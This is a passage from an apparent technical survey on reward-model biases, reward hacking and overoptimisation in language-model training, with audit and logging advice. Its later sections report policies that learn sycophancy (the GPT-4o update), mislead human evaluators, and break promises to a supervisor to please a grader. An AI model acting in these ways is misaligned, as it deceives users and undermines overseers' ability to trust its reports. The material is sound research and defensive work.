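To test the effect of hedging, Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four sets of questions. A sound reward model would rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. Hedging the correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. On arithmetic questions, the Llama-based Skywork model scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged correct one almost three-quarters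 of the time.

Favoring a direct answer makes sense when the answer is right, but the same Skywork model scored the plain version of a wrong answer higher than the hedged version about 99 percent of the time on arithmetic and 98 percent on MMLU's exam questions. Training a policy on such a score would teach it to sound certain when it is wrong. The AllenAI model did the opposite on one set of factual questions, scoring the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 63 percent of the time.

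Fein and colleagues also attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. The correlation between that label and whether the model had identified the correct answer ranged from zero for DeBERTa to 0.35 for the Skywork model built on Llama. Even the best of the five models therefore made only limited use of its apparent ability to identify the correct answer when it scored the confidence labels.

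### Agreement, answer order and familiar styles

For the last column of the table, Fein and colleagues added a sentence such as "I think the answer is 12" to the user's message. They kept only the questions that the reward model answered correctly without the suggestion, so favoring a wrong suggestion was clearly a mistake. The rates varied widely by subject. The AllenAI model favored the wrong suggestion 76 percent of the time on arithmetic and 27 percent on the factual questions.

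Some of this may be instability rather than deference to the user. The DeBERTa model chose the right answer every time before the user suggested it, but only 60 percent of the time afterward, so any change to the prompt seems to affect its choices. A control that adds an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about the weather, would measure this effect. The newer models agreed with correct suggestions between 84 and nearly 100 percent of the time, so instability explains less of their results.

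Answer order mattered too. With four options listed in the question's running text, the Skywork model built on Llama was 24 points more accurate on arithmetic when the right answer was at one end of the list than when it was at the other. The gap was zero on a set of reasoning tasks. The newer models tended to favour the first option, and DeBERTa the last. Few real prompts list their possible answers, so this matters less for ordinary chat than for multiple-choice tests.

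Finally, Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models prefer the style of particular language models. They calculated how probable each of 4,800 answers was under ten language models. An answer counted as typical of a model if that model gave it a higher probability than the others did. The correlation between typicality and score averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. The largest correlation, 0.37, was between the smallest Skywork reward model's scores and how typical the answers were of Qwen2.5-7B, so typicality accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in that reward model's score rankings.

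This last result is only a correlation. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B, possibly because that model happens to assign high probability to good answers. A controlled experiment would use one language model to rewrite another's answers in its own words, check that the content stayed the same, and compare the scores of the two versions.

### Removing the question, and changing it

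The tests so far changed surface features, which should barely affect a sound reward model's score. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) changed parts of the input that should matter. They measured how far each edit moved the score, in either direction, for four reward models that estimate whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct.

Deleting the question changed the scores least. Swapping in the question from another problem changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them more still, especially on primary-school arithmetic. Scores also changed a lot when the researchers deleted half the steps of the solution, and most when they left only the final answer. They conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent more than whether it solves the problem.

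The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A written solution usually repeats the question's numbers and states what it is looking for, so a mathematics teacher could mark many solutions without seeing the question. The researchers also changed the numbers in the question so that the solution no longer answered it, which should make a reward model lower its score.

The best-of-n results show more clearly how much the question matters. A small policy wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked one using either the full or an altered input. The figures are average accuracy across four problem sets. A single solution from the policy scored 24.8 percent on average.

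| What the reward model saw | Model that scores the whole solution | Model that scores each step |
|---|---|---|
| Question and solution | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution only | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Question and second half of the solution | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Question and first half of the solution | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Another problem's question, and the solution | 24.0 | 23.2 |

For the first reward model, selection added 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it, so removing the question eliminated more than a quarter of the benefit. With the wrong question, the selected solutions were no better than a single attempt, which would not have happened if the reward model ignored the question.

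Xu and colleagues found smaller differences with a stronger policy. Deleting the question lowered average accuracy from 66.5 to 66.1 percent with 16 solutions to choose from. But selection had raised accuracy by only 2.1 points, so there was little gain to lose.

These reward models evidently detect when a solution doesn't fit the question at all or uses different numbers from it. It is less clear that they would detect a solution that treats "at least three" as "at most three" but is otherwise correct. This misreading makes a natural controlled pair for testing a reward model on mathematics, and swapping whole questions is too crude to replace it.

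### Searching for features nobody has listed

A tester can only edit features that someone has thought of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used language models to suggest more. They count a feature as a bias if adding it raises the reward model's score on average while a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it. The search works as follows:

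1. Several language models answer prompts on one topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads the answers and scores and proposes features that seem to go with high scores. It isn't told that the aim is to find faults, so that it doesn't just list well-known biases.
3. A rewriter makes controlled pairs for each proposal, and both the reward model and the judge assess them.
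4. The proposals that the reward model likes most and the judge likes least survive, and a language model writes variations on them for the next round.
5. The survivors face new prompts and three different rewriters, a strict significance test and a check by the researchers.

Wang and colleagues searched 20 topics for features that move the score of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They found 17 candidates in 7 topics, and 10 of these held up on a final set of unseen prompts. The model led RewardBench 2 at the time and was one of the five that Fein and colleagues tested.

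The strangest feature was three spaces between words, which raised the score of answers to questions about politics. The search found it by accident, after a typo in one sampled answer led to the proposal "minor spelling or typographical errors". Such errors lowered the score, and repeated words lowered it more, but the next variation, extra spacing, raised it by 0.91. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, and the judge almost never preferred them. The effect appeared in many but not all conversational topics.

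Invented content is a more serious problem. In the search, the reward model gave higher scores to answers about events that never happened when they included a made-up quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues then tested a feature of their own, specific false details that were not obviously wrong. Adding these details raised the score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the version with them only 16 percent of the time. For comparison, turning an answer into a list raised the same model's score by 2.30 on how-to questions, and bold text raised it by 1.04.

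The choice of prompts also matters. Lists had an average effect of 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts, so a test on general prompts would have missed the preference for lists.

Not all ten biases are clear faults. One is suggesting a mental health professional to a distressed user who wants confirmation of a conspiracy theory, and some people would call that good advice. What counts as a bias depends partly on the judge's preferences, so the method will miss any bias the judge shares. It also tends to miss rare features. In a test with biases the researchers had planted, the search did best when the sampled answers included a fair share both with and without the feature.

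RewardExplainer, which He and colleagues published in September 2026, starts from individual comparisons instead of topics. A language model reads two answers and proposes features that might explain why one scored higher. The system tests each feature by adding it to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Explanations that pass both tests become positive examples for training the explainer, and the rest become negative examples. After training, the explainer can propose explanations for new pairs without editing the answers first.

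On one reward model, 48 percent of the trained explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 32 percent before this training and 36 percent for GPT-4o. Its best rates on two other reward models were 41 and 45 percent. The training helps, but more than half of its proposals still fail at least one test, so a plausible explanation needs checking before anyone acts on it.

He et al. used the system on 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B and grouped the results into six suspicious preferences. Some, such as padding and assertive wording, had appeared in earlier work. Others were less familiar, such as repeating the user's circumstances back to them or mentioning related topics nobody asked about. The most interesting is a preference for precise statements of uncertainty. In their example, the response adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a forecast, although nothing in the prompt supports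 those figures. The reward models that Fein et al. tested penalised "I'm not entirely sure", so a test of hedging should include both invented figures and plain admissions of doubt, since a model may reward the first and penalise the second.

### A minimal audit

A developer can audit the reward model before training a policy. The features below cover the effects seen most often in the controlled tests, plus two edits that should lower the score.

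| Feature | Edit | What a sound reward model does |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Restate existing points without adding facts | Still prefers right answers to wrong ones |
| Confidence | Add a plain hedge, or an unsupported percentage | Prefers a hedge on wrong answers, and gives no credit for the percentage |
| Formatting | Add or remove lists, headings and bold text | Reacts only where the format helps the reader |
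| Jargon | Replace plain words with technical ones | Changes little |
| Agreement | Add the user's opinion, right or wrong, to the prompt | Keeps its choice |
| Invented support | Add a false quotation or detail | Lowers the score |
| Real error | Change a number or reverse a conclusion | Lowers the score |

The last row provides a scale for the others, which is needed because raw scores have no common unit. On RewardBench 2, the average gap between right and wrong answers ranged from 0.005 to 20.2 points across the five models that Fein and colleagues tested. If a real error lowers the score by 1.5 points and padding raises it by 0.6, padding offsets 40 percent of the error's penalty. Developers can compare that percentage across models.

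The number of pairs needed depends on the smallest effect worth finding. If a feature wins 60 percent of its pairs, where 50 percent would be neutral, about 200 pairs give an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. Testing ten features means dividing that level by ten to limit false alarms, which raises the number to about 330 pairs per feature. Using 400, each from a different prompt, leaves room to discard bad edits. Detecting a feature that wins only 55 percent of its pairs would take about 1,300. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. At that rate, rewriting 4,000 answers twice, enough for ten features, would cost around $10, or more if the answers are long. Checking the edits will cost more than making them, because a person should read at least 50 per feature, and all of them where correctness is hard to judge.

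A threshold based on human preferences is often better than one based on an even split. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models preferred the version with more jargon 47.5 percent of the time, which is close to an even split, but people preferred it only 20.9 percent of the time. For length, the figures were 60.1 and 33.7 percent. A reasonable rule is to investigate any feature that the reward model prefers at least 10 percentage points more often than people do. Human preferences are a poor standard for hedging and invented support, where raters make the same mistakes as reward models, so those tests should use questions with known answers.

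For the second threshold, the tester takes pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, adds the feature to the wrong answer, and counts how often that answer now wins. A rate above 5 percent deserves attention, and a project with serious consequences should set a lower limit. These thresholds are starting points, and no study has shown that a reward model that meets them is safe to optimise against.

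The audit should report results by type of prompt, because an average over all prompts can hide an effect like the one for lists. The audit also covers only features that a person or language model has named and a rewriter can edit. Wang and colleagues note that some of the biases they found, such as triple spacing, may never matter, because a policy rarely writes that way to begin with. A policy can also find ways to raise the score that nobody has listed, and developers find these only by optimising against the reward model and examining what the policy writes.

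## What happens when a policy is optimised against the score

A reward model that ranks ordinary answers fairly well can still do harm when developers optimise against it. How much harm depends partly on whether they use the score to select answers or to train the policy.

### Selecting answers and changing them

In the earlier example of a one-feature scorer, quality and the feature are both standard normal and have a correlation of 0.6. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, so best-of-16 sampling raises average quality by 0.6 × 1.77, or about 1.06. Selecting with a perfect judge of quality would raise it by about 1.77.

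Now suppose the developers train the policy on the same score until the feature rises by 3. The predicted gain is 1.8, but the true gain depends on how the policy raised the feature:

| Method | Rise in the feature | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Training that makes naturally high-feature answers more common | 3.00 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Training that adds the feature and leaves quality alone | 3.00 | 1.80 | 0 |

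The last two policies get the same score, so the reward does not favour the useful change. If the feature is length, padding is easier to learn than thoroughness. Developers who looked only at the score would conclude that training had worked better than selection, even in the last case.

Selection is safer because it keeps the original link between the feature and quality, though that link may not hold when n is large. The best of 1,000 draws has an average feature value of 3.24. Only about one ordinary answer in 1,700 is that extreme, so the reward model's training data will contain few like it.

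### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Researchers compare amounts of optimisation by KL divergence, which they can calculate exactly for best-of-n. Let u be an answer's rank by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Under the starting policy every rank is equally likely, while the best of n answers has rank u with density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

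KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the average of log u for the best of n, which is −1/n. The logarithms are natural, so the results are in nats. The formula assumes that no two answers tie. It gives 1.84 nats for best-of-16 and 5.91 for best-of-1,000. Each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

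Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a policy is optimised against a proxy. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of those pairs. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the score the gold model gave the policy's answers.

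The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The coefficient a sets how much gold reward each unit of d brings, and b sets how fast that benefit shrinks as d grows. Both depend on the reward model and the method, so their values differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula is unreliable very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

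With invented coefficients of a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n looks like this:

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Here 16 samples give about four-fifths of the largest possible gain, and 60,000 samples do worse than 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then successfully used it to predict results up to n = 60,000.

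The two coefficients correspond roughly to two kinds of error. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold gain would be a fixed share of the proxy gain:

share = variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the noise and the gold score had equal variances, half of every rise in the proxy score would be a rise in the gold score. Such noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy, which lowers a, but it can never make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and so most of b, to the reward model's errors on answers unlike those it was trained on.

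Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Using four times as much data raised the gold score substantially, but repeating the same data four times did not. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n did to reach the same gold score. A policy can drift in ways that affect neither the gold score nor the proxy score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised. The methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead.

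Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies directly on preference pairs to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold measure of quality. Quality rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the starting model. With loose KL limits, the policies were often at their best after a quarter of the data.

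Both studies used a model as the gold judge, so their curves show what happens when a proxy's scores diverge from its labeller's. They don't measure any further harm from wrong labels.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves change with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the possible answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. The developers have M comparisons and a KL budget of K, and a share p of all possible answers suits any given prompt. No policy can then gain more than

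σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Shifting a normal distribution upwards by √(2K) standard deviations gives a KL divergence of exactly K nats from the original, which explains the K term in the formula. The other term comes from the amount of data. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The best of N normal draws averages no more than σ√(2 log N), and here N is at most about 2pM. The lower of the two limits applies.

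A developer should therefore set the KL budget at about log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. With 100,000 comparisons and p at one in a thousand, that is 4.6 nats, or roughly best-of-270. The rule also implies steeply diminishing returns to more data, since a 500-fold increase, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40 percent.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks and log M explained 99.0 percent, so the two fitted almost equally well. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better when the labels had no noise. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted badly in every case.

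The theory assumes that a comparison carries no information about answers outside it, but real reward models generalise across answers. The good fit is therefore stronger evidence for the slow growth than for the theory's explanation of it. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, not reinforcement learning, so the 4.6 nats in the example is a starting point for selection but not a safe limit for a training run.

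### A reward for length alone

How much of the improvement from training comes from a surface feature? In 2023, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length/target − 1|

They trained policies with 7 billion parameters on three kinds of task. Language models that imitate human annotators then compared the results with the starting policy. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won.

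| Task | Learned reward model | Length formula | Longest of 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 58 | 56 | 48 |
| Technical questions | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| Conversation | 63 | 64 | 52 |

The length formula did about as well as the learned reward models. When the researchers compared answers of similar length, only 2 percent of the rise in the learned score remained on the web questions, while 53 percent remained on the technical questions.

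The simulated annotators may have favoured length themselves, but that can't fully explain the results. On web questions, the policy trained for length wrote shorter answers than the longest-of-8 method, 118 tokens against 141, and still won more often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the policy reached the target length by writing more descriptively. Without the penalty, the win rate in conversation dropped from 64 to 51 percent.

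The result dates from a time when reward models were weak, and later work has qualified it. Rafailov and colleagues found that response length explained much more of what small policies learned than of what larger policies learned. Correcting for length did not stop overoptimisation in their experiments, so the policies must have been exploiting other features too. By 2026 some leading reward models penalised padding, though penalising length can lead policies to exploit another feature instead.

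### More convincing without being more correct

In the length experiments, a reader could see what had changed. Training could also make wrong answers harder to recognise, which would be worse. Wen and colleagues tested this by asking people to judge outputs from before and after training.

On the reading task, the policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge the choice and the argument. On the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

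| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | False positives before (%) | False positives after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two simplest tests passed | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not making less effort. The trained policy's wrong programs often passed all of those tests and were harder to read. On the reading task, the trained policy invented more persuasive evidence and contradicted itself less.

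These results are in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but there is no good evidence that ordinary training produces an effect of this size. The programming result would call for caution even without the bugs, because two easy tests are a much cruder reward than a trained model.

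### Legal prose without an answer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, built a proxy that ignored substance and gave points for citations, legal jargon and length, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on legal questions, requiring it to end each response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and tested it on 320 new questions.

| Measure | Before | After |
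|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 50.0 | 7.2 |
| Outputs with a readable answer (%) | 90.0 | 10.9 |
| Accuracy when it answered (%) | 55.6 | 65.7 |
| Average length (words) | 107 | 193 |
| Score for looking lawyerly (0 to 1) | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The score that neared its ceiling was a separate diagnostic that was not used in training. The training proxy rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, out of a maximum of 6.

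The missing answer lines account for the entire fall from 50 to 7 percent, so the fall isn't evidence that the policy lost legal knowledge. Outputs were limited to 256 tokens, but the proxy kept rewarding length beyond that limit. By the second half of training, outputs averaged 250 tokens, so many probably stopped before reaching the answer. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the policy had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. The answers it did give appeared to improve, but there were only about 35 of them and the improvement could be chance.

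Few developers would use such a crude reward, though a rubric that counted citations would encourage the same behaviour. The experiment shows how an incidental limit can turn a mild preference for length into a near-total failure. Sahoo and Shenk suggest asking the model to give its answer first and ending the reward for extra length before the response reaches the token limit.

### Agreement in a deployed chatbot

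The clearest case from a product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

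Before the release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model based on the positive results. It changed the system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

The user trial was a poor check because, like the new reward, it largely measured whether people liked the answers. The testers' unease was better evidence because it came from a different source. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes, so the exact cause remains uncertain. It has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

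### Policies that reason about the grader

A policy could also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version of OpenAI's o3 model from late in training broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. These versions had received no safety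 training, so the figures don't describe a released product. They suggest that reinforcement learning can make a policy more sensitive to what its grader rewards. Ordinary tests would miss this whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

### What a KL penalty can do

The usual KL penalty lowers the reward in proportion to the policy's divergence from the starting policy, so the rarer a feature was in the starting policy's answers, the larger the penalty for making it common. If half of those answers open with praise for the user, making all of them do so adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the divergence, provided nothing else changes. For a feature found in one answer in a thousand, the increase is 6.9 nats. The penalty is therefore better at preventing gibberish than flattery, padding or false confidence, which ordinary answers already contain.

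Experiments give mixed support for penalising a policy for moving away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping. It slowed the policy's movement, but the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, answers to web questions shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but the policy won only 45 percent of comparisons with the standard one.

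Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that a weaker KL penalty worked better over the range they tried. They trained policies to write stories, using a judge model that repeatedly chose between two new stories from the current policy. Reducing the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of comparisons. A strong penalty can evidently prevent real improvement as well as exploitation.

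No particular KL value is safe. In the legal experiment, accuracy on a small test set fell from 50 to 33 percent while the logged divergence was still below 0.01. Some training software reports KL per token and some reports it per answer, so developers can't simply copy a limit from another paper.

### Stopping on a gold reward

A more direct safeguard is to measure the gold reward during training and keep the version of the policy that scores highest. One of the story-writing experiments compared a policy trained against a specially trained judge with one trained against an off-the-shelf judge. The first policy peaked at 803 points but had dropped to 501 by the last measurement taken for both, when the second policy scored 542. The specially trained judge therefore looked worse at that measurement, but better when training was stopped at the right time.

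Raychev and colleagues also compared judges that reasoned before choosing with judges that gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on fixed pairs of stories, but policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached higher peaks in seven of eight matched settings. Policies trained with the reasoning judges also fell further after their peaks, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. A developer choosing between reward models should briefly train a policy with each and compare the resulting policies.

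The developer probably can't predict the peak from Gao and colleagues' curve precisely enough to skip measuring it. For reinforcement learning, the peak lies at d = e^(a/b − 1). If the true ratio a/b is 3.0 but the estimate from early data is 3.3, the predicted peak is at 99 nats instead of 55.

The gold measure needs to be independent of the proxy. In the story-writing study, both the gold model and the judges came from the Qwen3 family, and the judges had learned from the gold model's labels. When a different Qwen3 model compared the two kinds of policy, those trained by verdict-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is no clear advantage. The lawyerly score in the legal study was even less useful as a check because it rose with length, as the training proxy did.

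A 5-point drop in the acceptance rate between two checkpoints could easily be sampling error. If experts mark 200 answers from each checkpoint and accept about half, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points for each rate and about 5 points for the difference. When the best of many checkpoints is picked using such noisy results, part of its lead is luck, so developers should retest it on fresh prompts before relying on the result.

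### Ensembles and fresh labels

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. This makes it harder for a policy to profit from one model's peculiar mistakes. With k models whose errors have equal variance and a correlation of r, averaging leaves this share of the error variance:

r + (1 − r)/k

Averaging five reward models with independent errors leaves 20 percent of a single model's error variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models leave 60 percent, and adding more can't bring it below 50 percent. Reward models trained on the same labels will tend to overrate long or confident answers in the same way, and averaging can't remove a shared error. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce overoptimisation. They cite Eisenstein and colleagues (2023),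 whose title makes the more guarded claim that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Models that differ in base model and label source should have less correlated errors than copies that differ only in their random starting point.

Fresh labels address the problem that a policy moves away from the answers its reward model learned from. The developers pause training, collect labels on the policy's current answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out the possible benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. Suppose the developers cover a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. Every stage then contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and the total is

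R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The new labels add b·d·log k, so they help most when the policy has to move a long way and the old reward model quickly becomes unreliable. The calculation assumes that a and b are the same at every stage and that distances add across stages. Gao and colleagues did not test it.

A reward model needs new labels as well as fresh answers. In the story-writing experiments, the judge scored new stories at every step but was never trained on new labels, and the gold ratings could still fall. The new labels also have to come from people who can catch the policy's mistakes. I would have experts first label the answers whose proxy score has risen most since the last round, because those are the most likely to contain an exploit.

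### What to log

Developers should record the measurements below at regular checkpoints, on the same prompts each time, and keep the outputs so that someone can read them.

| What to log | Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy and gold scores | The proxy rises while the gold score stalls or falls | In the legal study the proxy climbed while correctness stayed flat |
| Correlation between proxy and gold across recent answers | It is near zero or falling | It ended at −0.02 in the legal study |
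| Length, and the share of outputs at the token limit | Outputs pile up at the limit | Average length reached 250 of 256 tokens |
| Share of outputs with a usable answer | A sudden fall | From 90 to 11 percent |
| Opening lines and repeated phrases | Many outputs become alike | 94 percent of the stories from one highly rated policy shared their first line |
| Agreement, confidence and formatting | A feature from the audit becomes much more common | Sycophancy in GPT-4o, which had no launch test |
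| Raters' verdicts on outputs known to be wrong | They accept more of them | The rise that Wen and colleagues reported, if it is real |
| Written reasoning about graders or hidden tests | It becomes more frequent | About 30 percent of transcripts in tests of two o3 training versions |
| Testers' free comments | Several people notice the same oddity | The testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off |

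The measurements should start before training. A correlation near zero at the first checkpoint means the reward model can't distinguish this policy's good answers from its bad ones, and the developers should fix that before they optimise. The written reasoning is an incomplete record. In tests of o3 training versions, Højmark and colleagues found actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent of transcripts, while the model mentioned the grader in its reasoning in only 30 to 32 percent.

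## Removing a known surface bias

When an audit shows that a reward model favours long answers, its developers can change the training data, the network's architecture, the finished score, or the activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes). Methods of all four kinds have reduced the bias they target. Showing that the policy improves is harder, because removing one bias can also remove useful information or make it easier for the policy to exploit another.

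### Changing the training data

The simplest fix is to balance the training pairs by weight. If the longer answer wins 600 of 1,000 pairs, developers can count each of the other 400 one and a half times, so that the two groups' effects on the model's preference for length roughly cancel. But this reduces the relative weight of every win by a longer answer. Some of those answers won because they included a step that the shorter one left out, so balancing also weakens the evidence that missing steps matter.

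Causal augmentation adds new pairs instead. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) have a language model list the qualities that should decide between answers to a question, then rewrite an answer to make one of those qualities better or worse. For the question about the seasons, the model might take a correct explanation and replace the tilt of the Earth's axis with the Earth's distance from the Sun, leaving the length and headings unchanged. The original should score higher because of its substance, since the two answers have the same length and headings. Other pairs differ mainly in style and are labeled as ties, which teaches the reward model to score both answers alike. Developers don't have to name the spurious features in advance, but they do have to rely on the language model to identify the right qualities and edit cleanly.

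A method called RRM, which needs fewer resources, pairs a good answer with one written for a different prompt and always labels the second answer the loser. The same answer can then win under one prompt and lose under another, so its length and formatting no longer predict the label. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this guarantee depends on the rule that an answer to another prompt always loses. That rule trains the reward model to prefer relevant answers, but not to distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one on the same topic.

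### Giving length its own output

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) changes the architecture. The reward model has two final layers on top of the same network, one for quality and one for length, and training applies the usual Bradley-Terry loss to their sum:

r = r_quality + r_length

Extra terms in the loss push r_length to correlate with the answer's length and r_quality not to. r_length captures the raters' preference for long answers so that this preference doesn't affect r_quality. After training, the developers discard r_length and use r_quality alone. However, real quality sometimes does correlate with length, and this training discourages r_quality from reflecting that.

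### Correcting the finished score

Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and adjust its scores. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) score a collection of answers, fit a smooth curve f that predicts the score from length, and subtract it:

calibrated score = r(x, y) − γ × f(length of y)

The constant γ sets the strength of the correction. The method needs no retraining and no new labels, which makes it tempting.

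Subtracting the curve of score against length can go wrong because the curve also picks up differences between prompts. Suppose scores rise by 1 point per 100 words across the whole collection, but by only 0.2 points among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the curve turns that mild preference for length into a penalty of 0.8 points per 100 words, and selection and training will respond to that penalty.

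### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues edit the list of numbers h from which the reward model computes its score. To find the part that represents length, they collect activations for padded correct solutions and for concise ones. They subtract the second average from the first and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction p. They then remove that direction from every answer's activations:

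h_new = h − α(p · h)p

With α = 1, nothing along p remains. Since the score is w · h + b, the edit changes it to

new score = old score − α(p · h)(w · p)

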